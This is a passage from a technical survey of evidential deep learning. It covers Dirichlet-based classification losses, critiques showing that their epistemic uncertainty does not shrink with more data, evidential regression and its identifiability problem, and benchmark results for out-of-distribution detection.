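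### The 2018 evidential loss

Sensoy and colleagues use no OOD examples. They considered three losses and chose the expected squared error, because the other two gave excessively high evidence and were less stable. For one training example the chosen loss is

Σ (y_k − p̂_k)² + Σ p̂_k (1 − p̂_k) / (S + 1),

where p̂_k is the average probability α_k / S, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first sum is the error of the average prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet.

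With the earlier evidence of (8, 0, 0), the loss is 0.08 if the first class is correct and 1.53 if the second is, compared with 0.83 for no evidence. A network that can't distinguish the classes therefore gets a lower loss by outputting no evidence than by outputting strong evidence for the wrong class.

Sensoy and colleagues found that this was not enough, because a network could keep some misleading evidence as long as it classified most examples correctly. They added a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the output Dirichlet, with the evidence for the correct class removed, to the flat Dirichlet. In the example, the penalty is 0 if the first class is correct and 2.12 if the second is. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network doesn't settle on flat outputs before it has learned anything.

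The paper illustrates the result by rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified it with high probability as a 2 at angles between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

But this loss is computed only on training examples. The penalty trains the network to output little evidence for in-distribution inputs that it would misclassify, and low evidence on OOD inputs has to come from generalisation.

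### Counts from feature density

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann tried to make evidence low by construction wherever training data are absent. Their design, introduced in *Posterior Network* (2020), first reduces the input to a short list of features, *z*. For each class it then estimates how densely the training examples are packed around *z*, using a normalizing flow (a network that can compute a probability density). The parameters are

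α_k = 1 + N_k × p(z | k),

where N_k is the number of training examples in class *k*. If a class has 5,000 examples and the density at *z* is 0.002, the evidence is 10. At a point where the density is a thousand times lower, the evidence is 0.01 and the parameter is almost back to 1. Because a density must integrate to one, it cannot be high everywhere.

*Natural Posterior Network* (2021) replaces the separate class densities with a single density for all classes, which sets the total evidence. An ordinary classifier then divides that evidence among the classes. The same method works for counts and continuous values, with other distributions in place of the Dirichlet. Both designs are trained to minimize the expected cross-entropy minus a small multiple of the Dirichlet's entropy, which favors wide output distributions.

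This approach detects unusual features, so it misses OOD images that the earlier layers map to the same features as familiar images, however good the density estimate is. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with only two features so that they could plot them. The density model gave high uncertainty away from the training features, as intended, but the network placed the OOD images in the same region as the familiar ones.

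### Labels do not reveal the right width

All these designs learn from examples with one label each. In Young's coin example, the chance of a label was either 10% or 90%, so the best prediction was 50%. The best prediction for a fair coin is also 50%. One label per example is therefore not enough to distinguish a narrow second-order distribution around 50% from a wide one with the same average.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) generalized this kind of problem in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Proper rules such as cross-entropy exist for ordinary probabilities, but Bengs and colleagues argued that virtually none exist for second-order distributions scored against labels.

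*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) analyzes two kinds of loss. The first averages the predictions in the Dirichlet and compares the result with the label. Many Dirichlets then do equally well, for the reason Malinin and Gales gave. The second compares each prediction with the label and then averages, as the expected squared error does. If the loss is convex, spreading out the distribution has no benefit, and a distribution concentrated on a single point is one of the best solutions. Such a distribution represents no epistemic uncertainty, however small the training set was.

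Testing this requires a standard for how wide the distribution should be. The paper uses the variation in an ordinary network's predictions when it is retrained on fresh datasets of the same size. It treats this as a reference rather than the truth, because the variation depends on the architecture and the training method. The task had one input and two classes, with training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and the reference was computed from 100 resampled datasets.

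The loss that averages last gave intervals that were far too narrow. Adding a penalty for narrow outputs widened the intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. All six penalty weights tried, between 0 and 0.5, left a relatively large distance from the reference.

In a second experiment, the team trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different random starts. The parameters varied widely between runs with the loss that averages first, and were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data with the loss that averages last. The penalty largely solved both problems. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that it stabilises training and sets a budget of uncertainty for the training data. The size of that budget depends on a weight that the engineer chooses.

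### What the network learns instead of a count

Shen and colleagues calculated exactly what that budget is. They began by showing that several losses with different justifications are the same loss. Take the expected cross-entropy plus λ times the KL divergence from the output to the flat Dirichlet. Dividing by λ doesn't change which output is best, and some algebra turns the result into

KL(output ‖ Dirichlet with parameters 1 + ν y_k) + constant, where ν = 1/λ.

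This is the 2019 Prior Network loss without the OOD examples. Posterior and Natural Posterior Networks also use this loss, because a Dirichlet's entropy equals its negative KL divergence to the flat Dirichlet plus a constant. In every case, the network learns to assign ν units of evidence to the observed label.

Their Theorem 5.1 follows when the labels vary. Let η_k(x) be the true probability of class *k* for input *x*. Averaging over the possible labels gives a single best output,

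α_k = 1 + ν η_k(x).

The best parameters do not depend on the number of training examples. For a three-class input with true probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 and λ = 0.01, they are (81, 16, 6) whether the network has trained on a thousand examples or a million. They always add up to K + ν, here 103, so K/S is 0.029 for every familiar input, whether it resembles many training examples or few. With marbles, by contrast, the concentration grows by 1 at every draw.

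The choice of λ also affects the prediction. With λ = 1, the best parameters in the same example are (1.8, 1.15, 1.05), and the top probability drops from 0.79 to 0.45. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on a training setting, although it should describe the data.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and perfect optimisation, so real networks might have behaved better. Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on datasets of increasing size and measured the average mutual information on held-out familiar inputs. Accuracy rose with more data, but the mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero.

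The proof doesn't quite cover the original 2018 loss, because Shen and colleagues analyse a version whose penalty applies to all classes, while Sensoy and colleagues exempt the correct one. With squared error, the best output is still independent of the sample size, but it has no simple formula. The exemption doesn't turn evidence into a count either. If an input always has the same label, more evidence for the correct class always lowers the original loss, so the evidence can grow as long as training continues.

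*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) had made a similar criticism. It required that uncertainty shrink as data accumulate and vanish in the limit, and argued that the Posterior Network loss fails this requirement for various settings of λ. Shen and colleagues found an error in two of the three proofs, which treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated at a single point as zero when it is minus infinity. One of the two claims no longer holds once the error is corrected. Theorem 5.1 implies a stronger version of the other, that uncertainty on familiar inputs never vanishes for any positive λ.

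### Why detection can still work

Theorem 5.1 describes the best output for inputs from the training distribution. It allows a network to give an OOD input less evidence than the fixed amount it gives familiar ones. The proof therefore concerns the scale of the evidence, and ranking inputs by evidence may still work well enough for detection, as Jürgens and colleagues also point out.

Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks with energy-based detectors, which Weitang Liu and others proposed in 2020. The energy of an input is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the classifier's raw outputs. Training lowers the energy of familiar inputs and raises that of OOD examples. If the Dirichlet parameters are those exponentials, the energy is −log S, so ranking inputs from lowest to highest concentration gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest energy.

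Two of their experiments support this reading. In one, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, and smaller values always gave better detection. A smaller λ sets a larger target for the evidence and weakens the pull towards the flat Dirichlet that is supposed to keep the uncertainty estimates reliable. In the other, they replaced the loss with a plain squared error between the logarithms of the parameters and of their targets. This loss has no Bayesian derivation, but networks trained with it detected OOD inputs about as well.

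Without OOD examples in training, however, the loss does not raise the energy of unfamiliar inputs. Detection then depends on the network's features producing little evidence for those inputs, which may vary with the architecture and the data.

### Distilling many networks into one

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single trained network, which can't show how the prediction would vary with different data or another training run. They first create this variation, then train one network to reproduce it.

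Bootstrap distillation first trains 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training set. Together they give 100 predictions for every training input. An evidential network then learns the Dirichlet distribution under which those predictions are most likely. The method still needs only one pass in use, but all 100 classifiers must be trained beforehand.

This method avoids the problem shown in the proof because the network's target is the spread of the classifiers' actual predictions, not a fixed amount of evidence per label. That spread narrows as more data bring the classifiers into agreement. In Shen and colleagues' test, the mutual information fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew. Bengs and colleagues' result on scoring rules doesn't apply, because the network learns from whole predictions rather than single labels.

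The scale may still be wrong because two random 80% subsets share most of their examples, so classifiers trained on them differ less than classifiers trained on fresh data. The variance of a simple average across such subsets is about a quarter of its variance across fresh datasets. The distilled network also inherits any error that all 100 classifiers share.

The next table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over four kinds of OOD input: house numbers, clothing, small photographs of other objects, and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Differential entropy is the entropy of the Dirichlet itself, another measure of its width. Belief Matching uses the shared loss with λ = 0.0001 and no density model. Ensemble distillation, from 2020, trains its 100 networks on the full dataset from different random starts.

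| Method | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior Network (2019 version) | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 2018 evidential loss | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Belief Matching | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Posterior Network | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Bootstrap distillation ranked first, but it beat Belief Matching, whose uncertainty does not measure missing data, by only about 0.01. A method can evidently detect OOD images well without estimating epistemic uncertainty correctly. Distillation helped more when the training set was CIFAR-100, where the average for mutual information was 0.76 for ensemble distillation and at most 0.71 for the methods that train on labels alone.

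With the same Natural Posterior Network and outputs, changing the measure of width raised the AUROC from 0.20, far worse than guessing, to 0.63.

### Two Bayesian derivations from 2026

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend evidential methods by reinterpreting the output. They derive the parameters from a tempered version of Bayes' rule, in which each label counts as τ observations instead of one. The penalty weight λ, which Shen and colleagues consider arbitrary, then equals 1/τ, so it specifies how strongly the data should outweigh the prior.

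They also prove that for large *S* the mutual information of a Dirichlet is about (K − 1)/(2S). For (100, 100, 100) the formula gives 0.0033 nats, or about 0.005 bits, which matches the first table. The score K/S therefore ranks confident outputs in nearly the same order as mutual information.

Liu and colleagues' experiments confirm that these measures rise and fall together, which is expected because all of them are computed from the same Dirichlet parameters. The comparison with an ensemble is more informative. As they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily, the ensemble's disagreement changed differently from the evidential scores. They conclude that evidential networks measure distributional uncertainty, and they accept the proof that this uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. They therefore give up the claim that the proof refuted, that these networks measure uncertainty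 about the model.

The paper's own method reduces the strength of the prior as evidence accumulates and applies the penalty to every class. The paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is not comparable with AUROC because its value for random guessing depends on the mix of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. With K/S or its equivalent as the score, the method reached 0.93 at separating CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers, against 0.85 for the best earlier evidential method. At separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, it reached 0.85, against 0.88 for the earlier method. The standard deviations between runs were 0.06 and 0.05, so neither difference is well established.

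*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses excessive evidence. The 2018 penalty does not apply to the correct class, so a network can lower its loss by enlarging its internal features. It may then assign large amounts of evidence to any input that produces large features, even noise. Tang and colleagues derive a loss whose penalty covers all classes. They also replace the last layer with one that measures the angle between an input's features and a learned prototype for each class, so the length of the feature vector no longer affects the evidence, which now has an upper limit.

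The new loss is squared error plus a KL divergence to the flat Dirichlet, the form that Shen and colleagues analysed. Theorem 5.1 therefore applies to it directly, but Tang and colleagues do not discuss the theorem. The upper limit depends on a learned scale and margin, so it doesn't make the evidence a count either. Tang and colleagues also prove that adding exactly 1 to the evidence minimises a bound on the error for new inputs. But they consider only additions of 1 or more, and the bound covers only inputs from the training distribution.

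The detection scores did improve. For networks trained on microscope images of blood cells, the AUROC on three other kinds of medical image was 0.72, 0.76 and 0.77. The 2018 method scored 0.31, 0.43 and 0.15, all worse than guessing. A deep ensemble of five networks scored 0.44, 0.60 and 0.51.

To see which change mattered, Tang and colleagues removed each in turn from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC is for house numbers:

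| Penalty on all classes | Angle-based layer | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67% | 0.33 |
| No | Yes | 80% | 0.82 |
| Yes | No | 74% | 0.83 |
| Yes | Yes | 92% | 0.94 |

Both changes helped, but accuracy also rose by 25 percentage points. Better classification alone can improve detection, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain is due to better uncertainty estimates.

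The benefit of the penalty also seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that weaker penalties detect better. The two groups used different losses and architectures, and their results for the same baselines also differ. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Shen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.96 for the 2018 method, while Tang and colleagues measured 0.80 for it and 0.94 for their improved version. For the Natural Posterior Network, the two groups measured 0.18 and 0.86, respectively. These gaps between test set-ups are larger than most of the improvements that either group reports on CIFAR-10.

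## Evidential regression: error bars from a single pass

Robots and simulators mostly work with continuous values, such as joint angles, speeds and distances. Evidential regression estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for such values in a single pass through one network, which saves time at every step of a rollout. Its main weakness is that the training data determine the total variance but not how much of it is epistemic.

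### Four outputs

Suppose each target value *y* comes from a Gaussian whose mean μ and variance σ² are unknown. In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) train a network to output a second-order distribution over μ and σ². They use the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β) and μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν).

The network outputs γ, ν, α and β for every input. The prediction is γ, and the two uncertainties are

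aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1) and epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1)).

With α = 3, β = 2 and ν = 4, the aleatoric variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0.25.

If Bayes' rule set ν and α, they would be counts, as with the Dirichlet distribution. Each new reading of the same quantity would add 1 to ν and ½ to α. The epistemic variance would then shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of readings, while the aleatoric variance would settle at the sensor's noise variance. But as in classification, the network outputs these numbers directly, without counting readings.

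### The loss

Averaging over all the means and variances in the second-order distribution gives a Student-t distribution for *y*, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its centre is γ, it has 2α degrees of freedom (fewer mean heavier tails), and its squared width is

w² = β(1 + ν) / (να).

The first part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the density that this curve gives to the true value. The second part is a penalty on evidence that accompanies an error:

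λ |y − γ| (2ν + α).

For an error of 2 and α = 3, the penalty is 22λ if ν = 4 and 10λ if ν = 1, so the network can reduce its loss by lowering the evidence where it makes errors.

Amini and colleagues could not reuse the penalty from classification, because the KL divergence to a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. When they used a tiny amount of evidence instead of zero, the results depended heavily on the amount they chose. Meinert and Lavin (2021), in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that the Bayesian counts would justify ν + 2α as the total evidence instead of 2ν + α.

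The uncertainty estimated for OOD inputs depends heavily on the penalty weight λ. When Amini and colleagues trained networks on the curve y = x³, lowering λ made the uncertainty outside the training range fall to zero, and raising λ inflated the uncertainty.

### The original depth test

In their main experiment, Amini and colleagues trained networks to estimate the distance to every pixel in a photograph. They used more than 27,000 indoor images from NYU Depth v2 for training and outdoor driving scenes from ApolloScape as OOD inputs. The evidential network was more uncertain about the driving scenes, and Amini and colleagues report that it detected OOD inputs about as well as ensembles and dropout did.

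Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence levels and observed frequencies. On familiar images, it was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for ensembles and 0.126 for dropout. The evidential network took 0.003 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.010 seconds for five networks running in parallel.

Kitchens and motorways look very different, so this was a fairly easy OOD test. In a reply to reviewers, Amini and colleagues agreed that their method does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data.

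### Equal likelihoods, different uncertainties

A Student-t distribution has only three parameters (centre, width and degrees of freedom), but the network outputs four numbers. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) examine the consequences in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*. With α = 3, every pair of β and ν for which β(1 + ν)/ν = 2.5 gives the same likelihood:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
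|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.475 | 1.2375 | 0.0125 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

The total variance is always 1.25, the variance of the Student-t distribution. The epistemic part can be anything between 0 and 1.25. More data of the same kind would not determine the epistemic part, because the likelihood of any possible target is the same in every row.

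The penalty does differ between rows, but the difference doesn't reflect what the data leave unknown. For any nonzero error, a smaller ν means a smaller penalty. The loss is therefore lowest when ν approaches zero and β shrinks with it, which would label all the variance as epistemic, even if it came entirely from sensor noise.

*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proposes using two outcomes for the same input to provide the missing information. Two outcomes with the same unknown mean vary together, and under the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution their covariance equals the epistemic variance. Pairs of outcomes could therefore distinguish an epistemic variance of 0.25 from one of 0.625. However, most datasets have only one outcome per input.

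### Why it often works all the same

In practice, training ends before ν reaches zero, and the final value of ν varies with the input. To see why, Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 noisy points from the curve y = x³.

The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν falls fastest where the network is slow to fit the data. Most of the fall happens early in training, when errors are large. Later the errors are small, and ν, β and α must change together to keep the width right, which slows the optimiser. When Meinert and colleagues tried a simpler loss that did not tie ν to the width, common optimisers quickly drove ν to zero and made the score useless.

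The "epistemic" variance therefore mostly reflects how hard a region was to learn. This can be a reasonable proxy for missing knowledge, since regions with few examples are often hard to learn. For an OOD input, the network extrapolates ν from the values it learned on familiar inputs, so detection depends on the extrapolated value.

The aleatoric estimate was too small even on familiar inputs. The noise in the cubic data had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the estimate from the aleatoric formula peaked at only about 0.7. The width *w* was close to 3. Meinert and colleagues therefore propose *w* as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

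When they repeated the depth test, 1/√ν was less useful than the original epistemic score, which was almost the same as *w*. They then trained an ordinary network to output a mean and a variance. Its standard deviation was well calibrated after 26,000 training steps. After 45,000 steps, it was less well calibrated but better at separating driving scenes from indoor ones. Much of the method's success in this test may therefore have come from fitting a variance, and little from the second-order distribution.

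Meinert and colleagues can only speculate about the reason. In their other experiments, the width became far too large where the model fitted badly. This widening is a useful warning when the real noise is small, but it could be hard to see with a noisy sensor.

Noise can also distort ν, because the penalty uses the raw error. In another test, the noise variance was a hundred times larger on one side of the input range than on the other, and the epistemic estimate included some of that noise. A modified loss that divides the error by the predicted width gave a more even estimate.

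They conclude that the method is a heuristic, which agrees with the general proofs against evidential losses. They still consider it valuable where a high score only means that a person should take over, since this use depends more on how the scores rank inputs than on their scale.

### Several outputs at once

A robot's position has three coordinates, and their errors may be correlated. Meinert and Lavin model these correlations with the Normal-Inverse-Wishart distribution, which replaces the single variance σ² with a covariance matrix. Their network needs *n*(*n* + 3)/2 + 1 outputs to predict *n* values, which is 10 for a position and 91 for twelve joint angles.

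The likelihood has the same flaw as before. Meinert and Lavin drop the penalty and fix the ratio between the two evidence counts, which for a single output means 2α = rν for a constant *r*. If α = 3, choosing r = 1.5 gives ν = 4, and choosing r = 6 gives ν = 1. The engineer's choice of *r* therefore determines which of two rows of the table applies, and Meinert and Lavin accept that the uncertainties may need rescaling afterwards.

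The ranking now depends on α, which the data determine through the tails of the distribution. But tail events are rare, so estimating α takes many examples. Meinert and Lavin simulated 200 fits for each of several sample sizes and found that the estimates were biased when samples were small.

They also trained 100 networks on 300 points around a noisy circle, with fewer points on one side. On average, the evidence was lower where the points were sparse, although individual networks varied. With enough data, the evidence rose everywhere, as expected if it acts as a count of observations. The sparse side still contained training examples, so the experiment does not show how the method behaves on OOD inputs.

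### When evidence shrinks too far

Low evidence can also make predictions worse. Wu, Shi and colleagues analyse this in *The Evidence Contraction Issue in Deep Evidential Regression*. During training, the likelihood pulls the prediction γ towards the target with a strength of

(2α + 1)(y − γ)ν / [(y − γ)²ν + 2β(1 + ν)].

With α = 3, β = 2 and an error of 1, the strength of the correction is 1.17 when ν = 4 but only 0.017 when ν = 0.01. At the lower value, the network hardly corrects its prediction and instead accounts for the error with high uncertainty. Recovery is difficult because the network uses softplus, a function that keeps ν positive but becomes almost flat as ν approaches zero.

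This happens only if β doesn't shrink along with ν. In the earlier table β does shrink, and the pull for an error of 1 is 1.17 in every row. The danger is that ν falls alone and the predicted distribution becomes extremely wide.

Wu and colleagues add the squared error divided by the total variance to the loss, and treat the variance as a constant so that the new term changes only the prediction. This strengthens the pull but does not fully solve the problem, because the new term also vanishes as ν approaches zero with β fixed. On nine standard datasets, the root mean squared error was no higher than the original method's, for example 3.02 instead of 4.23 on power-plant data. The likelihood improved on some datasets and got worse on others. They did not test OOD detection.

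A similar problem affects α. Both variances become infinite as α approaches 1, and Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* that the network then stops learning from the example. The network computes α as 1 + softplus(o), where *o* is a raw output. At o = −10, the slope of softplus is only 0.00005, so α barely changes. Their repair adds the term

−λ₁ |y − γ| log(exp(α − 1) − 1).

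The logarithm inverts the softplus, so the term equals −λ₁ |y − γ| o, and its slope with respect to *o* is zero only when the error is zero. Ye and colleagues derive a similar term for the multivariate version. One drawback is that the added term raises α most where the error is largest, while the original penalty lowers it there, so the result may depend on the two weights.

On the NYU depth data, the repair reduced the calibration error from 0.137 to 0.029. When Ye and colleagues started training with α near 1, the repair reduced the error from 0.226 to 0.024. They also report better separation of OOD images. But Amini and colleagues had measured a calibration error of 0.033 for the unrepaired method on the same dataset. The repair clearly helps a stuck network, but its benefit in normal training is less certain.

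### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still use the original loss unchanged. *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026), for example, uses it with λ = 0.1. The review *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) applies the criticisms of evidential classification to regression as well.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a detailed comparison in *Trust It or Not*. They add a Normal-Inverse-Wishart output for each point to MASt3R, a model that reconstructs a 3D scene from a pair of photographs. The next table averages the results over two indoor datasets and one outdoor driving dataset. AURC is the average error that remains as the most uncertain points are removed. AUSE measures how far the uncertainty ranking falls short of a perfect one. Lower AURC and AUSE are better, as is a higher rank correlation between uncertainty and error.

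| Method | AURC | AUSE | Rank correlation | Time per image pair (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 16 passes | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 1,226 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 317 |
| MASt3R's own confidence | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 49 |
| Mean and variance only | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 70 |
| Evidential | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 81 |

The evidential version did best among the single-pass methods, but its lead over predicting a plain mean and variance was small in AURC and AUSE. The ensemble clearly beat it on both measures but took about four times as long. Part of the evidential version's performance comes from an added component that corrects the predicted points; removing it raised the AUSE from 0.05 to 0.09 on one indoor dataset.

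Zhu and colleagues then compared scores from the same network on another dataset, ETH3D. The rank correlation was 0.35 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.31 for aleatoric uncertainty, so separating the two provided some useful information. Treating the three coordinates as independent reduced the epistemic correlation to 0.32.

In a system that tracks a moving camera while building a map, weighting points by evidential uncertainty reduced the error in the camera's path from 0.0287 to 0.0268. A separate test used the same uncertainty score to detect the edges of transparent and reflective objects, where 3D reconstruction often fails. Its AUROC was 0.48, compared with 0.45 for MASt3R's own confidence, so both did worse than random guessing.

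In particle physics, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025) had more success with missing data. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, they trained networks to replace slow calculations of particle collisions, using training data with noise or gaps in some regions. Evidential regression, Bayesian networks and ensembles all identified those regions.

*Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) found that five-network ensembles predicted well on large, smooth datasets but were unreliable on small ones. On one small dataset, their error was 69% higher than the evidential network's.

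Other regression methods also produce error bars of the wrong size on unfamiliar inputs. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods from the Bayesian, ensemble, distributional, quantile and conformal families. Under the most severe shifts, intervals meant to contain 95% of true values contained only 40% to 75% on average for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. Ensembles' uncertainty estimates still ranked predictions correctly by error, but their intervals were too narrow.

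Some newer systems avoid the identifiability problem by counting real observations. *HERE* (2026), a method for robot exploration, stores evidence in a grid over the mapped space and updates the Normal-Inverse-Gamma parameters with Bayes' rule as observations arrive. This suits a map because the robot can observe the same place repeatedly. It is harder to apply to a simulator of a robot's motion, because the robot rarely returns to exactly the same joint angles and speeds.

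## Benchmarks on single inputs and what their scores mean

The AUROC figures for image classifiers in the earlier sections come from the same basic test. Researchers train a classifier on one collection of images, then mix in images from another and check whether the added images get higher uncertainty scores. The result depends heavily on which images they add and which they count as OOD. For example, the Mahalanobis method, described below, ranked first in one benchmark and did barely better than chance in another.

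### How a test is built

Researchers often train a network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, then compare its uncertainty on new CIFAR-10 photographs with its uncertainty on house numbers from SVHN. Poor set-up can make such a test too easy. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out that some earlier papers tuned their detectors on the OOD images used for testing, and that others used OOD images with obvious artefacts. OpenOOD is a shared suite of datasets and code meant to prevent these mistakes. Version 1.5 has separate OOD images for tuning, with classes that do not appear in the test. Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 photographs from one OOD collection because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. According to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the project's code page, version 1.5 was still the latest release in June 2026, though the suite had gained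 more detectors and another set of shifted images.

OpenOOD divides the OOD datasets into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near datasets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain photographs of other objects, and the far ones contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) still lists these as the popular choices. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so it is hard to say which other images resemble them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them, so "near" ImageNet images are harder to detect by definition.

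The next table gives the AUROC of five detectors that work on an ordinary trained classifier. The first uses the probability of the predicted class, and the second the energy score described earlier. Nearest neighbours measures the distance from an input's features to those of similar training images. The Mahalanobis method measures the distance to the closest class average, allowing for how the features vary together. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing a score.

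| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. It also does much worse on ImageNet with a transformer classifier than with the convolutional network used here. The published comparison includes neither deep ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout, so it does not show how Bayesian methods would rank.

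In a harder version of the test, Zhang and colleagues add corrupted, restyled and resampled images of the familiar ImageNet classes and count them as in-distribution, because their classes haven't changed. Most detectors' AUROC on the near collections then falls by more than 10%. When the highest class probability is used as the detection score, AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.61. These detectors evidently react to changes in appearance as well as to new classes.

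### Graded corruption

Other benchmarks use familiar images that have been corrupted, such as a blurry photo of a dog, as OOD inputs. They vary the amount of corruption in controlled steps, so researchers can see how uncertainty changes as the shift grows. The true label is still known, so researchers can also check whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and measured calibration error, here the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

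The methods had similarly low calibration errors under mild corruption, but ensembles of ten networks did best under severe corruption. Most of the benefit came from the first five members. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the ordinary one, so the ensembles' advantage wasn't simply due to size.

Temperature scaling failed under severe corruption. It divides a classifier's raw outputs by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out familiar images, and that number no longer fits when the images change. The method also has little effect on how well confidence ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. In Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD tests, it raised the AUROC of the highest class probability from 0.880 to 0.881 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.760 to 0.771 for ImageNet.

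Ovadia and colleagues also showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, so no prediction could be correct. Most methods still made confident predictions.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, all built on the same pretrained network and each run with five random seeds. The methods included ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and two evidential methods. For OOD detection, half the test images were clean and half were corrupted at level two out of five, which reduced accuracy by 27%.

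The Mahalanobis method detected the corrupted images best, but it was the only method trained on a mixture of clean and corrupted images, with the same corruption level as in the test. At level three, deep ensembles and shallow ensembles (one shared network with several output layers) detected them better. At levels four and five, the Mahalanobis method did worse than an ordinary classifier. Its low score in OpenOOD fits this pattern, since the OOD images there show new classes rather than the corruptions it had trained on.

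In these two studies, ensembles are therefore the safest choice for unknown kinds of corruption. But CIFAR-10 results are a poor guide to larger problems. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their 13 tasks on CIFAR-10, the ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.5 or less with the ImageNet ranking in nine of them.

The two datasets also gave different results on whether uncertainty remains useful for finding mistakes under corruption. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest corruption level, while the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones hardly changed. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy and AUROC fell together. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's wider range of training images may explain the difference.

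### Does disagreement beat entropy?

Mucsányi and colleagues found that, for almost every method on ImageNet, the average entropy of the individual predictions detected corrupted images better than mutual information did. In theory, mutual information should detect OOD inputs better, because entropy also rises when a familiar image is ambiguous, and the average entropy is supposed to measure only aleatoric uncertainty.

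With Monte Carlo dropout, the two scores were about equally good under mild corruption, but mutual information became the worse of the two as corruption increased. The shallow ensemble was the best method of its kind at level two when using its most successful score, but it did no better than an ordinary classifier when using mutual information.

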